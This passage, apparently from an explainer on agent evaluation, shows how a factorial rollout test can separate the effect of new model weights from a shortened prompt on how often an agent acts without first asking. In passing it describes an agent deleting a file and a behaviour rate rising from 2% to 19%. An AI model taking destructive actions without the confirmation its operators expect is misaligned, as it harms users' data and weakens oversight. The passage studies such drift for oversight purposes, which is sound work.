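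The test needs many rollouts because the interaction combines the errors of four rates. The 95% margin of error on the 12-point interaction is about 5 points with 400 independent jobs per combination, and about 10 points with 100. The old scaffold also has to include the old memory and settings. Even then, the mixed versions may behave badly just because their parts don't match. Reading the rollouts can help distinguish such a mismatch from drift, for example by showing that the agent deleted a file after misunderstanding an unfamiliar tool.

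The order of the changes can also mislead a reviewer. If the scaffold change came first, the rate would have risen from 2% to 4%, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 400 jobs per version. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the shorter prompt, because the model almost always asked anyway. When the weight update then raised the rate from 4% to 19%, the new weights would seem to be the whole cause. Only a test of the new weights with the old prompt, where the rate is 5%, would show that the deleted reminder makes a large difference with the new weights.
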